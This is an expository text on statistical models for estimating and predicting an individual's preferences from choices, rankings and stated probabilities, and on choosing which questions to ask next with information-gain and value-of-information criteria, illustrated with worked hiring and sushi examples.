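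The new model also takes much longer to fit. For the cameras, sampling the utility functions took between 3 and 17 minutes, while logit took 2 to 7 seconds. But the analyst can reuse the samples when new choices arrive, so most of this computation happens only once.

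## Predicting one person's preferences

A new customer at a sushi restaurant may answer three or four questions before losing patience, which is too few to estimate her preferences from her answers alone. Even a full ranking of ten kinds of sushi would not be enough, because the maximum likelihood estimate for her favourite would be infinite. The restaurant has thousands of answers from other customers. A pooled model, fitted to all of them as if they came from one person, gives finite estimates but makes the same prediction for everybody. The restaurant needs a model that uses other customers' answers to supplement hers but still allows her preferences to differ from theirs.

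### Attributes of people and alternatives

One solution is to assume that people with similar attributes have similar tastes. In the 2013 model of Azari Soufiani and colleagues, the utility of alternative $j$ to person $i$ is

$$u_{ij} = \delta_j + x_i B z_j^{\mathsf T} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the intrinsic utility of alternative $j$, which is the same for everyone. The row vector $x_i$ lists person $i$'s attributes, such as age, and $z_j$ lists the alternative's attributes, such as price. The matrix $B$ has a row for each attribute of a person and a column for each attribute of an alternative, so $x_i B$ gives the weights that person $i$ puts on the alternative's attributes. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is independent noise for each person and alternative.

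Suppose a staff member's attributes are whether they work in engineering and whether they manage people (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each candidate has a score for experience and one for technical skill. The analyst estimates

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with engineering in the first row and management in the second. Dina is a manager outside engineering, so $x = (0, 1)$ and her weights are 0.5 for experience and 0.2 for skill. Emil is an engineer who manages nobody, so his weights are 0.2 and 0.6.

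| Candidate | Experience | Skill | $\delta$ | Mean utility to Dina | Mean utility to Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Ana's mean utility to Dina, for example, is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7. The predicted ranking is Ana, Chloe, Ben for Dina and the reverse for Emil. Chloe has the best scores but a negative $\delta$, perhaps because of a weak reference that everyone has read. For an engineer who also manages people, the weights add up to 0.7 and 0.8, and Chloe comes first. The analyst can make all these predictions without asking any of the three a question.

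Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested the model on simulated people, so they knew each person's true order of mean utilities. The fitted model's order for a person was closer to the truth than the ranking that person had reported, because the estimate averages out noise across many people. The test favoured the model, since the simulated people followed it exactly.

People with the same attributes often disagree, and the model treats all of this disagreement as noise. If Gita is also a manager outside engineering, the model makes the same predictions for her as for Dina, even if Gita has chosen Ben over Ana twenty times. Her answers slightly change the estimate of $B$ for everyone, but the model never uses them as evidence about her in particular.

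How much the attributes help depends on the data. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, fitted Plackett–Luce models to 4,000 sushi rankings and predicted pairwise preferences in 1,000 others. Adding the customers' gender, age and time spent on the questionnaire to the attributes of the sushi improved the predictions of a single Plackett–Luce model. But when they divided customers into two or three types and used only the top few places of each ranking, the personal attributes could make predictions worse, which they explain as overfitting. Predictions were best when they used the top six or seven places instead of the full ranking, probably because people take less care when ranking things they dislike.

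The entries of $B$ can also be misleading even when the predictions are good. In an example from the same paper, a carmaker offers two cars to two customers with different incomes. One car costs more and uses less fuel than the other. One version of $B$ implies that richer people care more about fuel economy and dislike high prices more, while another implies that richer people prefer expensive cars. Both versions give the same choice probabilities for both customers, so no number of answers about these two cars can distinguish between them. If the carmaker adds a car that is expensive *and* uses a lot of fuel, the first version predicts that it will be unpopular with the richer customer, while the second predicts that it will be popular.

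Predicting answers and recovering a person's weights are therefore different goals. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies both for randomly drawn pairs of alternatives. If people answer without noise, an analyst can efficiently learn to predict their answers, but cannot recover the weights for many distributions of pairs. With normal or Gumbel noise, even learning which alternative is better can take an impractical number of answers, because the pairs may be nearly tied. If Ana's mean utility is 0.02 above Ben's and the noise is standard Gumbel, Dina chooses Ana 50.5% of the time, and the analyst needs about 27,000 answers to be 95% sure of seeing a majority for Ana. But wrongly recommending Ben would lower Dina's mean utility by only 0.02, so the result matters more for describing her preferences than for satisfying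 them.

### Types of people

A mixture model does use a person's own answers to make predictions about that person. It assumes that the population contains a few types, each with its own Plackett–Luce model. If $\alpha_r$ is the share of people who belong to type $r$, the probability that a person belongs to that type after giving some answers is

$$w_r = \frac{\alpha_r\, P(\text{answers} \mid \text{type } r)}{\sum_s \alpha_s\, P(\text{answers} \mid \text{type } s)}.$$

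Suppose 60% of a staff have weights of 4, 2 and 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the other 40% have weights of 1, 2 and 4. Dina, a member of this staff, says she prefers Ben to Chloe. This answer has probability 2/3 for the first type and 1/3 for the second, so the probability that she belongs to the first type rises from 60% to 75%. If she then chooses Ana over Chloe, it rises to 92%. The predicted probability that she prefers Ana to Ben rises from 53% to 58% after the first answer and to 64% after the second, although she has never compared them.

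This last prediction cannot exceed 67%, the figure for the first type, however many answers she gives. Even if she always picks Ana over Ben, the model still predicts that she will pick Ben a third of the time. Adding types reduces this problem but leaves fewer people for estimating each type.

The types can also be impossible to recover from the data. If half of a staff gives three candidates weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the other half gives them 1, 2 and 4, every pair of candidates splits the staff evenly. The same is true with weights of 100, 10 and 1 and of 1, 10 and 100, so an analyst who asks each person to compare one pair cannot tell moderate disagreement from extreme disagreement. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) proved that unlinked pairwise answers never determine a mixture of two or more types. They also showed that,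 with at least four alternatives, two types become identifiable if people report their top three in order, or if the analyst combines top-two rankings with pairwise comparisons. They left the question open for three or more types.

### A distribution for each person

Mixed logit replaces the types with a continuous range of tastes. If $g$ is the density of the coefficients in the population, the distribution of person $i$'s coefficients $\beta_i$ after some answers is

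$$p(\beta_i \mid \text{answers}) \propto g(\beta_i) \prod_t P(\text{answer } t \mid \beta_i).$$

Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayes when they also give the parameters of $g$ a prior and estimate everything together. It weakens the objection that a prior is hard to justify, because most of the information about Dina's likely preferences comes from other people's answers rather than the analyst's opinion.

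Dina's own answers affect the prediction more when people vary more. Suppose that in each of two staffs, the average probability of choosing Ana over Ben is 2/3. Members of the first staff have similar probabilities, while most members of the second choose the same candidate nearly every time but disagree about which one. The arithmetic is easiest if the individual probabilities follow a beta distribution, because the population then counts as a fixed number of imaginary answers added to Dina's own. Suppose the first staff counts as 20 answers for Ana and 10 for Ben, and the second as only 0.4 and 0.2. If Dina chooses Ben three times in a row, the predicted probability that she will choose Ana next is 20/33, or 61%, in the first staff and 0.4/3.6, or 11%, in the second, compared with zero if the estimate used only her answers.

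As with the four imaginary staffs earlier, only repeated answers can tell these two apart. If everyone chose Ana with probability 2/3, a person's two answers would agree 56% of the time. In the first staff they agree 57% of the time, and in the second 83%. More generally, if a share $q$ of all answers favour Ana and a share $a$ of people give the same answer twice, the variance between people's choice probabilities is

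$$\text{Var}(p) = \frac{a - q^2 - (1-q)^2}{2}.$$

The total variance of the answers is $q(1-q)$. Differences between people account for about 3% of it in the first staff and 62.5% in the second, and the rest is each person's own noise.

This calculation assumes that the noise is independent each time a person answers. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, the analyst will mistake memory for stable taste. Two answers per person are also enough to estimate the variance of the individual probabilities, but not to tell whether those probabilities form one broad cluster or two separate ones. Analysts therefore usually assume that coefficients follow a normal distribution, which pulls the estimates for anyone with unusual tastes towards the average until that person has answered many questions.

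The normal distribution also causes a problem when the analyst wants to measure preferences in money. A person's willingness to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the coefficient for price. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024) explain in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities* that a normally distributed price coefficient can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the average willingness to pay does not exist. One remedy, from Train and Melvyn Weeks, is to specify a distribution for willingness to pay directly.

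### Utility without a formula

Mixed logit and the attribute model normally treat utility as a weighted sum of attributes. Such a sum cannot assign higher utility to five years of experience than to both two and eight unless the analyst adds a squared term.

A Gaussian process model does not need a formula for utility. It assumes that the utilities of any list of alternatives have a joint normal distribution, and that similar alternatives have highly correlated utilities. A common choice for the covariance is

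$$\text{Cov}(u_j, u_k) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_j - z_k \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of each utility and $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation falls as the attributes become less alike.

Suppose Dina's utilities for Ana, Ben and Chloe each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in each comparison has variance 1. Dina chooses Ana over Ben. If Chloe's utility has a correlation of 0.8 with Ana's and none with Ben's, the probability that Dina will choose Chloe over Ben rises from 50% to 70%. If Chloe's utility is uncorrelated with both, the probability rises to 61%, because Dina's choice is also evidence that Ben's utility is low.

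The analyst can use other people's answers by modeling the covariance between two utilities as the similarity of the two alternatives times the similarity of the two people. Emil's opinion of Ana then counts as weak evidence about Dina's opinion of Chloe. The personal part of the attribute model is a special case, because if the entries of $B$ have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance, the covariance between two personal utilities is proportional to $(x_i \cdot x_k)(z_j \cdot z_l)$.

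This model replaces an assumption about the shape of utility with one about similarity, and a poor choice of $\ell$ can make it either ignore relevant answers or treat very different candidates as interchangeable. Predictions also revert to the average for alternatives unlike any in the data. With many attributes, most alternatives are unlike any in the data, so a weighted sum may do better when answers are scarce. Computation time is also a limit, because the time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of utilities.

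### Asking people for their own probabilities

The analyst can also ask Dina how likely she is to choose Ana. Blass, Lach and Manski (2010), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, asked for such probabilities in a survey about the reliability of electricity supply in Israel. They were concerned that surveys give people less information than they would have when making a real choice. A household that has to pick one of two electricity services must guess at whatever the description leaves out, but stating a probability lets it express its uncertainty. The noise here represents facts that the household does not know yet but expects to know when it chooses, rather than slips or changes of mind.

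With Gumbel noise, a stated probability converts directly into a difference in utility. If Dina says that she would choose Ana over Ben with probability 80%, that one answer gives the same estimate as eight choices out of ten. When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the log odds are

$$\ln \frac{P_i(A)}{P_i(B)} = (z_A - z_B) \cdot \beta_i$$

and the analyst can estimate average preferences by regression. Blass and colleagues recommended a regression that fits the median instead of the mean. It requires no particular distribution of tastes, and it copes with people who answer 0% or 100%. Their log odds are infinite, but the median does not depend on how far out the extreme values are.

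This regression is less useful for predicting individuals. Kettlewell and colleagues point out that estimating each person's coefficients this way requires more answers per person than there are coefficients, and surveys rarely collect that many. The method also assumes that everyone faces the same amount of uncertainty, which is unlikely if people disagree about how much a description leaves out. Kettlewell and colleagues propose combining mixed logit with a beta distribution for reporting errors, such as rounding 78% to 80%.

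They tested the two kinds of question in an Australian survey about alternative-fuel cars, randomly assigning people either to choose a car or to state probabilities. The results were broadly similar, but only the stated probabilities revealed a dislike of cars that run on liquid petroleum gas, which later sales confirmed. The probabilities also showed more variation in people's tastes for vehicle size and fuel type, and the model was easier to fit to them. Some of the extra variation could come from how people use numbers, since a cautious person who never goes above 70% looks less decided than someone with the same preferences who often says 95%.

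### From a prediction to a recommendation

Once the analyst has a probability distribution over Dina's possible utilities, the standard recommendation is the alternative with the highest posterior expected utility:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \int u_j(\theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{answers})\, d\theta$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the unknown parameters and $u_j(\theta)$ is the mean utility of alternative $j$ to Dina. This can differ from the alternative that she is most likely to rank first. Suppose her answers leave two possibilities, and the noise is standard Gumbel:

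| | Probability | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if Dina cares about experience | 55% | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Utility if Dina cares about skill | 45% | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected utility | | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Probability that Dina ranks the candidate first | | 40% | 33% | 27% |

Chloe is the best recommendation, although she is the candidate Dina is least likely to rank first. Recommending Ana would be slightly better than recommending Chloe if Dina cares about experience, but much worse if she cares about skill. Ana is still the best guess for someone who only wants to predict Dina's choice.

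The answer changes again if the analyst can suggest two candidates and let Dina choose. Ignoring noise, a shortlist of Ana and Ben gives her a utility of 4 in either case. Her expected utility is 3.55 with Ana and Chloe, and 3.45 with Ben and Chloe. The best shortlist is therefore Ana and Ben, even though Chloe is the best single recommendation.

Expected utility also depends on using the same unit in both rows. If we multiply the second row by four, it still ranks Ben first, Chloe a close second and Ana last, but Ben's expected utility rises to 7.2 and Chloe's to 7.05, so the recommendation changes. A random utility model would produce these larger values if Dina's answers were much more consistent under the second possibility, but greater consistency need not mean that more is at stake for her. An analyst can avoid the problem by measuring utility in money, or by giving the best and worst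 outcomes the same values under every possibility, but either choice is a judgment about what to treat as equal.

### Is the noise part of the preference?

The recommendation above uses mean utilities, which makes sense if the noise is error. If Dina's tastes change from day to day, the noise is part of what she wants, and she gains from choosing at the last minute because she can go to whichever restaurant appeals more at the time. Suppose two restaurants have the same mean utility to her, with standard Gumbel noise. Letting her choose between them that evening is worth ln 2, or 0.69 units of utility, if the noise reflects her mood, and nothing if it is error. She chooses each restaurant with probability one half in both cases.

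There is also evidence that some people vary their answers on purpose. In the experiment in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), people chose between lotteries and received the outcome of one randomly selected round. Some questions appeared three times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of participants changed at least one answer. Fluctuating tastes or mistakes could explain this result, which is the usual finding. But the researchers also asked questions three times in a row, after telling participants they would, and 71% still gave different answers to the same question.

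Tastes are unlikely to change in the few seconds between identical questions, and people who make mistakes have little reason to reconsider. Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants who had switched answers why they did so, and 79% said they had switched deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. Since only one randomly chosen round counted, choosing the first lottery twice and the second once amounts to taking the first with probability 2/3. In some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to have their choice made by a simulated coin flip, and 29% did so at least once.

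Under expected utility, a coin flip between two lotteries is worth the average of the two, so it can't beat the better one, even before the fee. This holds for any single draw of utilities, so random expected utility can't explain paying for the coin either. Cautious stochastic choice is one theory that can. It assumes that people are unsure how to value risk and judge each option by its least favourable valuation. Suppose one lottery is worth €10 on one valuation and €4 on another, and a second lottery is worth €4 on the first and €10 on the other. A cautious person counts each lottery as worth €4. If a coin flip between them is worth €6.50 on both valuations, the person would pay up to €2.50 for the coin.

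When participants switched answers, it was almost always on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten, half of the participants still gave different answers to a single question asked three times. In similar tests, 34% switched when choosing between payments at different dates and 42% when dividing money between people. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a survey of later work, that people who like to randomise in one kind of decision tend to do so in others.

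Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the switching. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could explain it if people draw new noise even for consecutive questions that they know are identical. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate several explanations of why people choose mixtures of options. Ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most of the mixing, and a real preference for mixtures accounted for only a small part.

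Deliberate randomisation would also affect noise estimates based on repeated questions. People who hedge may split their answers more evenly than independent draws would, so their preferences would look weaker than they are. Spacing the questions out and paying for every answer would reduce the incentive to hedge, although the payments would give people a different reason to diversify.

Suppose Dina chooses Ana over Ben for a job eight times out of ten. An analyst who thinks the other two answers were mistakes should recommend Ana. If Dina's judgment changes from day to day, it would be better to ask her again just before the decision. If she was hedging, she might prefer a lottery that gives Ana an 80% chance of the job.

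## Choosing which question to ask next

If Dina will answer only three or four questions, the analyst should choose them carefully. She may have an obvious answer to one question, while her answer to another may depend so much on noise that it reveals little about her preferences. The usual way to choose is a loop:

1. Estimate Dina's utilities from her answers so far, and work out how uncertain the estimates are.
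2. For each question the analyst could ask, list the possible answers, the probability of each, and how certain the analyst would be after hearing it.
3. Ask the question with the highest expected certainty.
4. Add the answer to the data and return to step 1.

Statisticians call this Bayesian experimental design, and the number that measures certainty in step 2 is the information criterion. The loop needs an initial estimate, so Azari Soufiani and colleagues begin with a few randomly chosen questions.

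### Two types and three questions

Suppose Dina's weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe are either 4, 2 and 1 or 1, 2 and 4, and the analyst considers both equally likely. If she chooses Ana over Chloe, the probability of the first set of weights rises from 50% to 80%. If she chooses Ana over Ben, it rises only to 67%. The opposite answers lower it to 20% and 33% respectively.

Entropy puts these changes on a common scale. If the first type has probability $p$, the analyst's uncertainty in bits is

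$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This entropy is 1 bit at the start, 0.92 when $p$ is 67%, 0.72 when $p$ is 80%, and 0 when the analyst is sure. Asking "Ana or Chloe?" therefore yields 0.28 bits and asking "Ana or Ben?" yields 0.08. The first question is better unless it costs more than 3.4 times as much.

A question with more options can yield less information. If Dina names her favourite of all three, the expected gain is only 0.20 bits, because she will name Ben two times in seven, and both types choose him equally often. A full ranking yields 0.32 bits, just 14% more than asking "Ana or Chloe?" alone.

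It might seem simpler to ask whichever question has the least predictable answer, a method called uncertainty sampling. That doesn't work here, because the analyst gives each candidate a 50% chance in every pair. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) contrasts this method with information gain, which measures how much the answer would reveal about the preferences behind it:

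$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{type}).$$

The second term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the analyst knew Dina's type. It is 0.92 bits for Ana and Ben but 0.72 bits for Ana and Chloe. In a deterministic model this term is zero, so the question with the least predictable answer is also the most informative. With random utilities, an analyst who ignores the term may keep asking about near-ties.

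### Three measures of certainty

An exact calculation is usually too slow when there are more than a few possible types, so analysts treat the uncertainty about the utilities as a normal distribution centred on the current estimate. The inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, describes how much the analyst knows, and each answer adds to this matrix.

For a Bradley–Terry comparison in which one candidate wins with probability $p$, an answer adds $p(1-p)$ to the precision of the estimated difference between the two utilities, which is most when the candidates are evenly matched. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) states the opposite, that comparisons reveal nothing when a person is almost indifferent. Its formula is correct for a different quantity, the overall size of the person's utilities relative to the noise. Lopsided pairs are better for estimating that quantity, ideally ones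 where the favourite wins about 92% of the time.

Analysts have several ways to turn the precision matrix into a single score. *D-optimality* uses its determinant, which grows as the region that probably contains the true utilities shrinks. *E-optimality* uses its smallest eigenvalue, which is the precision of the least certain weighted combination of the parameters. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proposed a third measure, the pairwise certainty criterion, which depends on how clearly the analyst can order the alternatives:

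$$\min_{j \ne k} \frac{|\text{mean}(\theta_j - \theta_k)|}{\text{sd}(\theta_j - \theta_k)}$$

The ratio is large when the estimated difference between two alternatives is much larger than its uncertainty. The analyst finds the pair with the smallest ratio and chooses the question that should raise this minimum the most.

The criteria can favour different questions. Suppose the analyst has asked about Ana and Ben many times but knows little about Chloe:

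| Pair | Estimated lead | Standard deviation | Ratio | Growth in determinant if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana over Ben | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Ana over Chloe | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Ben over Chloe | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 12% |

Under D-optimality, the analyst asks about Ben and Chloe, because the difference between them is very uncertain and they are a little more closely matched than Ana and Chloe. Under the pairwise certainty criterion, the analyst asks about Ana and Ben. That question is more useful to a committee with one job to fill, because Chloe is very unlikely to be the best.

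Another problem with E-optimality is that the question it favours depends on whose utility the analyst sets to zero, an arbitrary choice that should not matter. It favours asking about Ben and Chloe if Chloe's utility is set to zero, but about Ana and Chloe if Ana's is. The other two criteria do not depend on this choice.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, as in the full version of Thurstone's law. In the example, with Chloe's utility set to zero, Ana's and Ben's utilities each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.92, so the difference has variance 0.16. Azari Soufiani and colleagues print a plus sign before the covariance, which would give a variance of 3.84 and lower the ratio from 0.5 to 0.1. They define the criterion in terms of the standard deviation of the difference, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

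### Choosing whom to ask

In their 2013 experiments, Azari Soufiani and colleagues asked each person for a full ranking, so the analyst only had to decide whom to ask next. They used the attribute model, in which a person's attributes affect their utilities. If twenty engineers and two managers have answered, another manager's ranking will usually add more information than another engineer's.

They simulated groups of 100 people, some with weak shared preferences and high noise, others with strong shared preferences and less noise. After each new ranking, they measured how well the estimated order agreed with the true one. One test looked at the group's order, based on the utilities that everyone shares, and another looked at each person's own order. The criterion for individual orders should in principle be averaged over everyone's attributes, but this was too hard to compute, so they used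 the group criterion in both tests.

They also ran the tests on the sushi rankings. Since nobody knows the true utilities of real customers, they estimated the parameters from 1,000 customers and treated those estimates as the truth.

| Data | Goal | Performance, best first | Examples of differences significant at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared preferences | Group order | No clear order | None |
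| Strong shared preferences | Group order | E-optimality, pairwise certainty, random, D-optimality | First two over random, with 34 to 44 rankings |
| Weak shared preferences | Individual orders | Pairwise certainty, E-optimality and random about equal, D-optimality (with under 50 rankings) | E-optimality over D-optimality, with 24 or 25 rankings |
| Strong shared preferences | Individual orders | E-optimality, pairwise certainty, random, D-optimality | E-optimality over D-optimality, with 29 to 42 rankings |
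| Sushi | Group order | None worked well | None |
| Sushi | Individual orders | Pairwise certainty, the rest about equal | None |

The paper concludes that the new criterion can significantly improve estimates of a group's order. The evidence comes from one range of sample sizes in one simulated dataset, where E-optimality generally did even better. The results at the eleven sample sizes in that range are not independent, because each sample contains all the rankings in the previous one. With so many comparisons at the 90% level, some should appear significant by chance.

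The researchers were surprised that D-optimality did worse than choosing people at random. This may be because D-optimality favors certainty about every parameter, including the effects of personal attributes, which do not matter for the group's order. For the sushi data, they suggest that tastes are mostly personal, so there is little shared order to find.

### Questions that take longer to answer

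A ranking of ten hotels contains more information than a choice between two, but it also takes longer. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the expected gain by the cost. If $G$ is the information criterion and $w(h)$ is the cost of question $h$, the analyst asks the question that maximises

$$\frac{E[G \text{ after the answer to } h] - G \text{ now}}{w(h)}.$$

To estimate the costs, they timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who ranked New York hotels by dragging them into order. The hotels were anonymous, with only a guest rating, a price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. One group of 202 workers ranked complete sets of two to ten hotels, and the other 206 ranked their top few out of ten. Straight lines fitted to the average times gave

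$$t_{\text{full ranking of } l} = 5.33\,l \quad \text{and} \quad t_{\text{top } k \text{ of } 10} = 32.25 + 1.38\,k$$

in seconds. Workers earned $0.30 for an average of 341.5 seconds, or $3.16 an hour. At that rate, the cost in dollars is $0.0047\,l$ for a full ranking and $0.028 + 0.0012\,k$ for a top-$k$ ranking.

By these formulas, comparing two hotels takes 11 seconds and choosing a favourite from ten takes 34. Ranking all ten takes 53 seconds by the first formula and about 45 by the second. The researchers suggest that most of the time goes into reading the descriptions and forming an opinion, which people must do even if they only name a favourite.

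If ten alternatives are equally good and people follow the Plackett–Luce model, asking for a full ranking provides more information about differences in utility per unit of time than asking for a favourite or comparing a randomly chosen pair. A full ranking provides about 14 times as much information as one pair but takes only about five times as long. Choosing a favourite from the ten provides the least information per unit of time, because it provides 1.8 times as much as a pair but takes more than three times as long.

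Zhao and colleagues then simulated a hiring decision with ten candidates. An analyst had $0.90 to spend on questions to 20 employees to predict the choice of a separate group of five. The analyst started with 50 random pairwise comparisons and could then ask for more pairwise comparisons, favourites or full rankings. The researchers measured how far the predicted chances of winning were from the true ones under two voting rules, averaging over 400 trials.

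D-optimality, E-optimality and a version of the pairwise certainty criterion performed about equally well, and all three did significantly better than choosing questions at random. With $0.85 spent, the error was 15% lower with the pairwise criterion than with random questions. Reaching an error of 0.064 cost 20% less with the pairwise criterion than with random questions under one voting rule, and 23.5% less under the other.

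These savings come from favourable conditions, since the analyst was fitting the same family of models, Plackett–Luce, that generated the simulated answers. Real people may also rank ten hotels less carefully than they compare two, which would make full rankings less informative than the model predicts.

Much of the saving may also come from the type of question rather than the choice of whom to ask. Under D-optimality, the analyst almost always asked for a full ranking. For $0.90, the analyst can get 19 full rankings from a pool of 20 people, so the order in which people are asked can hardly matter. Simply asking randomly chosen employees for full rankings might have done almost as well, but the experiment did not test this.

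Other kinds of question may provide even more information for the time and effort they take. Instead of asking which of two options a person prefers, an analyst can ask how much one attribute would have to change to make the two options equally good. Burnat cites an experiment with 83 roofing professionals in which this took only about 15% more time and effort than a comparison. If questions are chosen by information per unit of time and effort, this kind is worthwhile when it provides over 15% more information than a comparison.

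Burnat also simulated fatigue by giving each of these questions a larger penalty than the last. As fatigue grew, the total number of preference questions fell from 159 to 70, and the average loss from the final recommendation rose from 0 to 0.14. These are averages over only five simulated users per setting. Burnat notes that real fatigue may also make answers noisier, which the simulation did not include.

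### Information that does not change the decision

An analyst can learn a great deal about Dina without improving the recommendation. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1956 that information gain suits experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world" and not to reach decisions. If the goal is a decision, the analyst should ask how much better off Dina will be after the answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define the expected value of information of a question $q$ as

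$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_r P(r)\, \max_j E[u_j \mid r] \; - \; \max_j E[u_j]$$

where $r$ runs over the possible answers and $u_j$ is the utility of recommending alternative $j$. The first term is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, and the second is that of the best recommendation now.

In the example with two types, mean utilities are the natural logarithms of the weights, so all three candidates start with an expected utility of 0.69. After "Ana or Chloe?", the analyst recommends whichever one Dina chose, with an expected utility of 1.11. After "Ana or Ben?", the recommendation has an expected utility of 0.92, so the questions are worth 0.42 and 0.23 units of utility. The first is still more valuable, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.4. If the first question took Dina twice as long to answer as the second, the two measures would lead to different choices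 of question.

Suppose earlier answers have raised the probability of the first type to 90%. Asking "Ana or Chloe?" would still yield 0.10 bits of information. But even if Dina chose Chloe, the first type would remain more likely, at 69%, and the analyst would still recommend Ana, so the question has no value for the decision.

Vendrov and colleagues use this distinction to criticise information criteria, since often only a small part of what an analyst could learn affects the recommendation. The pairwise certainty criterion has the same weakness if it covers every pair. When Ana is far ahead and Ben and Chloe are nearly tied for last, the analyst will ask about Ben and Chloe. When predicting one person's top choices, Zhao and colleagues avoid this by counting only pairs that affect those choices. For a single winner, these pairs are the leader and each rival.

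Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, give a more general account of what an experiment is worth. They propose that more informative experiments should be better, that an experiment's value should depend only on what it can reveal, and that the value of a finding should not depend on what a different answer would have revealed. An analyst who follows these principles must in effect assign a value to every possible finding and maximise the expected total. Entropy reduction and testing a single hypothesis about someone's preferences are both special cases. In their theory, each answer rules out some utility functions with certainty, so the theory does not directly cover noisy answers.

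The main practical difficulty with the value of information is computing it. The analyst has to find the best recommendation for every possible answer to every possible question, and a catalogue of a million products has about 500 billion pairs to ask about.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) proved in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that if people answer without noise, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best set to ask about. Finding the best shortlist is easier than finding the best query directly, and building the shortlist one alternative at a time gives a provably good approximation.

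In the earlier example, Dina probably cares about either experience or skill, and Chloe is the best single recommendation but Ana and Ben make the best shortlist. "Ana or Ben?" is also the best question. With standard Gumbel noise it is worth 0.93 units of utility, compared with 0.41 for "Ben or Chloe?" and 0.34 for "Ana or Chloe?". If Dina answered without noise, any of the three questions would reveal what she cares about, so all would be worth 1. With logit noise, the best shortlist is not guaranteed to be the best question, but there is a theoretical limit on how much value the analyst can lose by asking it.

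The same result suggests a quick search method. The analyst starts with any two products, works out the best recommendation after each possible answer, and uses those two recommendations as the next question. If the answers contain no noise, each round gives a question at least as valuable as the last. Vendrov and colleagues extend the approach to very large catalogues. They adjust the attributes of imaginary products until the question is as valuable as possible, then substitute the closest real products.

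### Looking more than one question ahead

All these methods choose each question as if it were the last, which can be a mistake. When the first type has a probability of 90%, asking "Ana or Chloe?" once is worth nothing, but asking it twice is worth something if Dina draws fresh noise each time. She then has a 10% probability of choosing Chloe twice. If she does, the probability of the first type falls to 36% and the analyst should recommend Chloe, which raises Dina's expected utility by 0.39. Before she answers, the pair of questions is therefore worth about 0.04. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) describes the same problem in recommendation systems, where a one-step calculation can miss two questions that are useful only together.

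Information gain would not miss them, because each question has a positive score on its own. An advantage of a criterion that ignores the decision is that it counts progress that has not yet changed the recommendation.

Looking only one step ahead can give much worse results in related problems. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) studies searches that aim to find as many items of some kind, called targets, as possible. Suppose a searcher can check two of three items. Two are linked, so that either both are targets or neither is, with a 40% chance of both. The third has a 50% chance of being a target. A searcher who looks one step ahead checks the third item first because it is the likeliest target, then checks one of the linked items, and finds 0.9 targets on average. A searcher who starts with a linked item can check the other linked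 item if the first is a target, and the third item if it is not. This finds 1.1 targets on average.

Garnett and colleagues proved that a search that looks further ahead can outperform one that looks less far ahead by any factor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this result as a limit of their method. But the result concerns searches in which every target found adds to the score. In preference elicitation, questions matter only for what they reveal, so the result does not show how much is lost by looking only one step ahead when choosing each question.

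Looking only one step ahead can also perform nearly as well as the best possible strategy. *Multi-Step Bayesian Optimization for One-Dimensional Feasibility Determination* (2016) calculates that strategy for a special problem, finding where a function of one variable exceeds a threshold when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. In its experiments, looking one step ahead achieved at least 98% of the optimal performance.

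More general guarantees depend on diminishing returns. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes a condition called adaptive submodularity, which in essence requires that a question never become more valuable after other questions are answered. If this holds and more information never hurts, choosing one question at a time reaches the goal with close to the fewest questions possible. The value of information in Dina's case violates the condition, because "Ana or Chloe?" is worth nothing at first but 0.15 after she has chosen Chloe once. A more basic problem is that noise may leave the analyst unsure even after asking every question. The paper therefore replaces the original goal with a similar one that accounts for noise and can be pursued effectively one question at a time.

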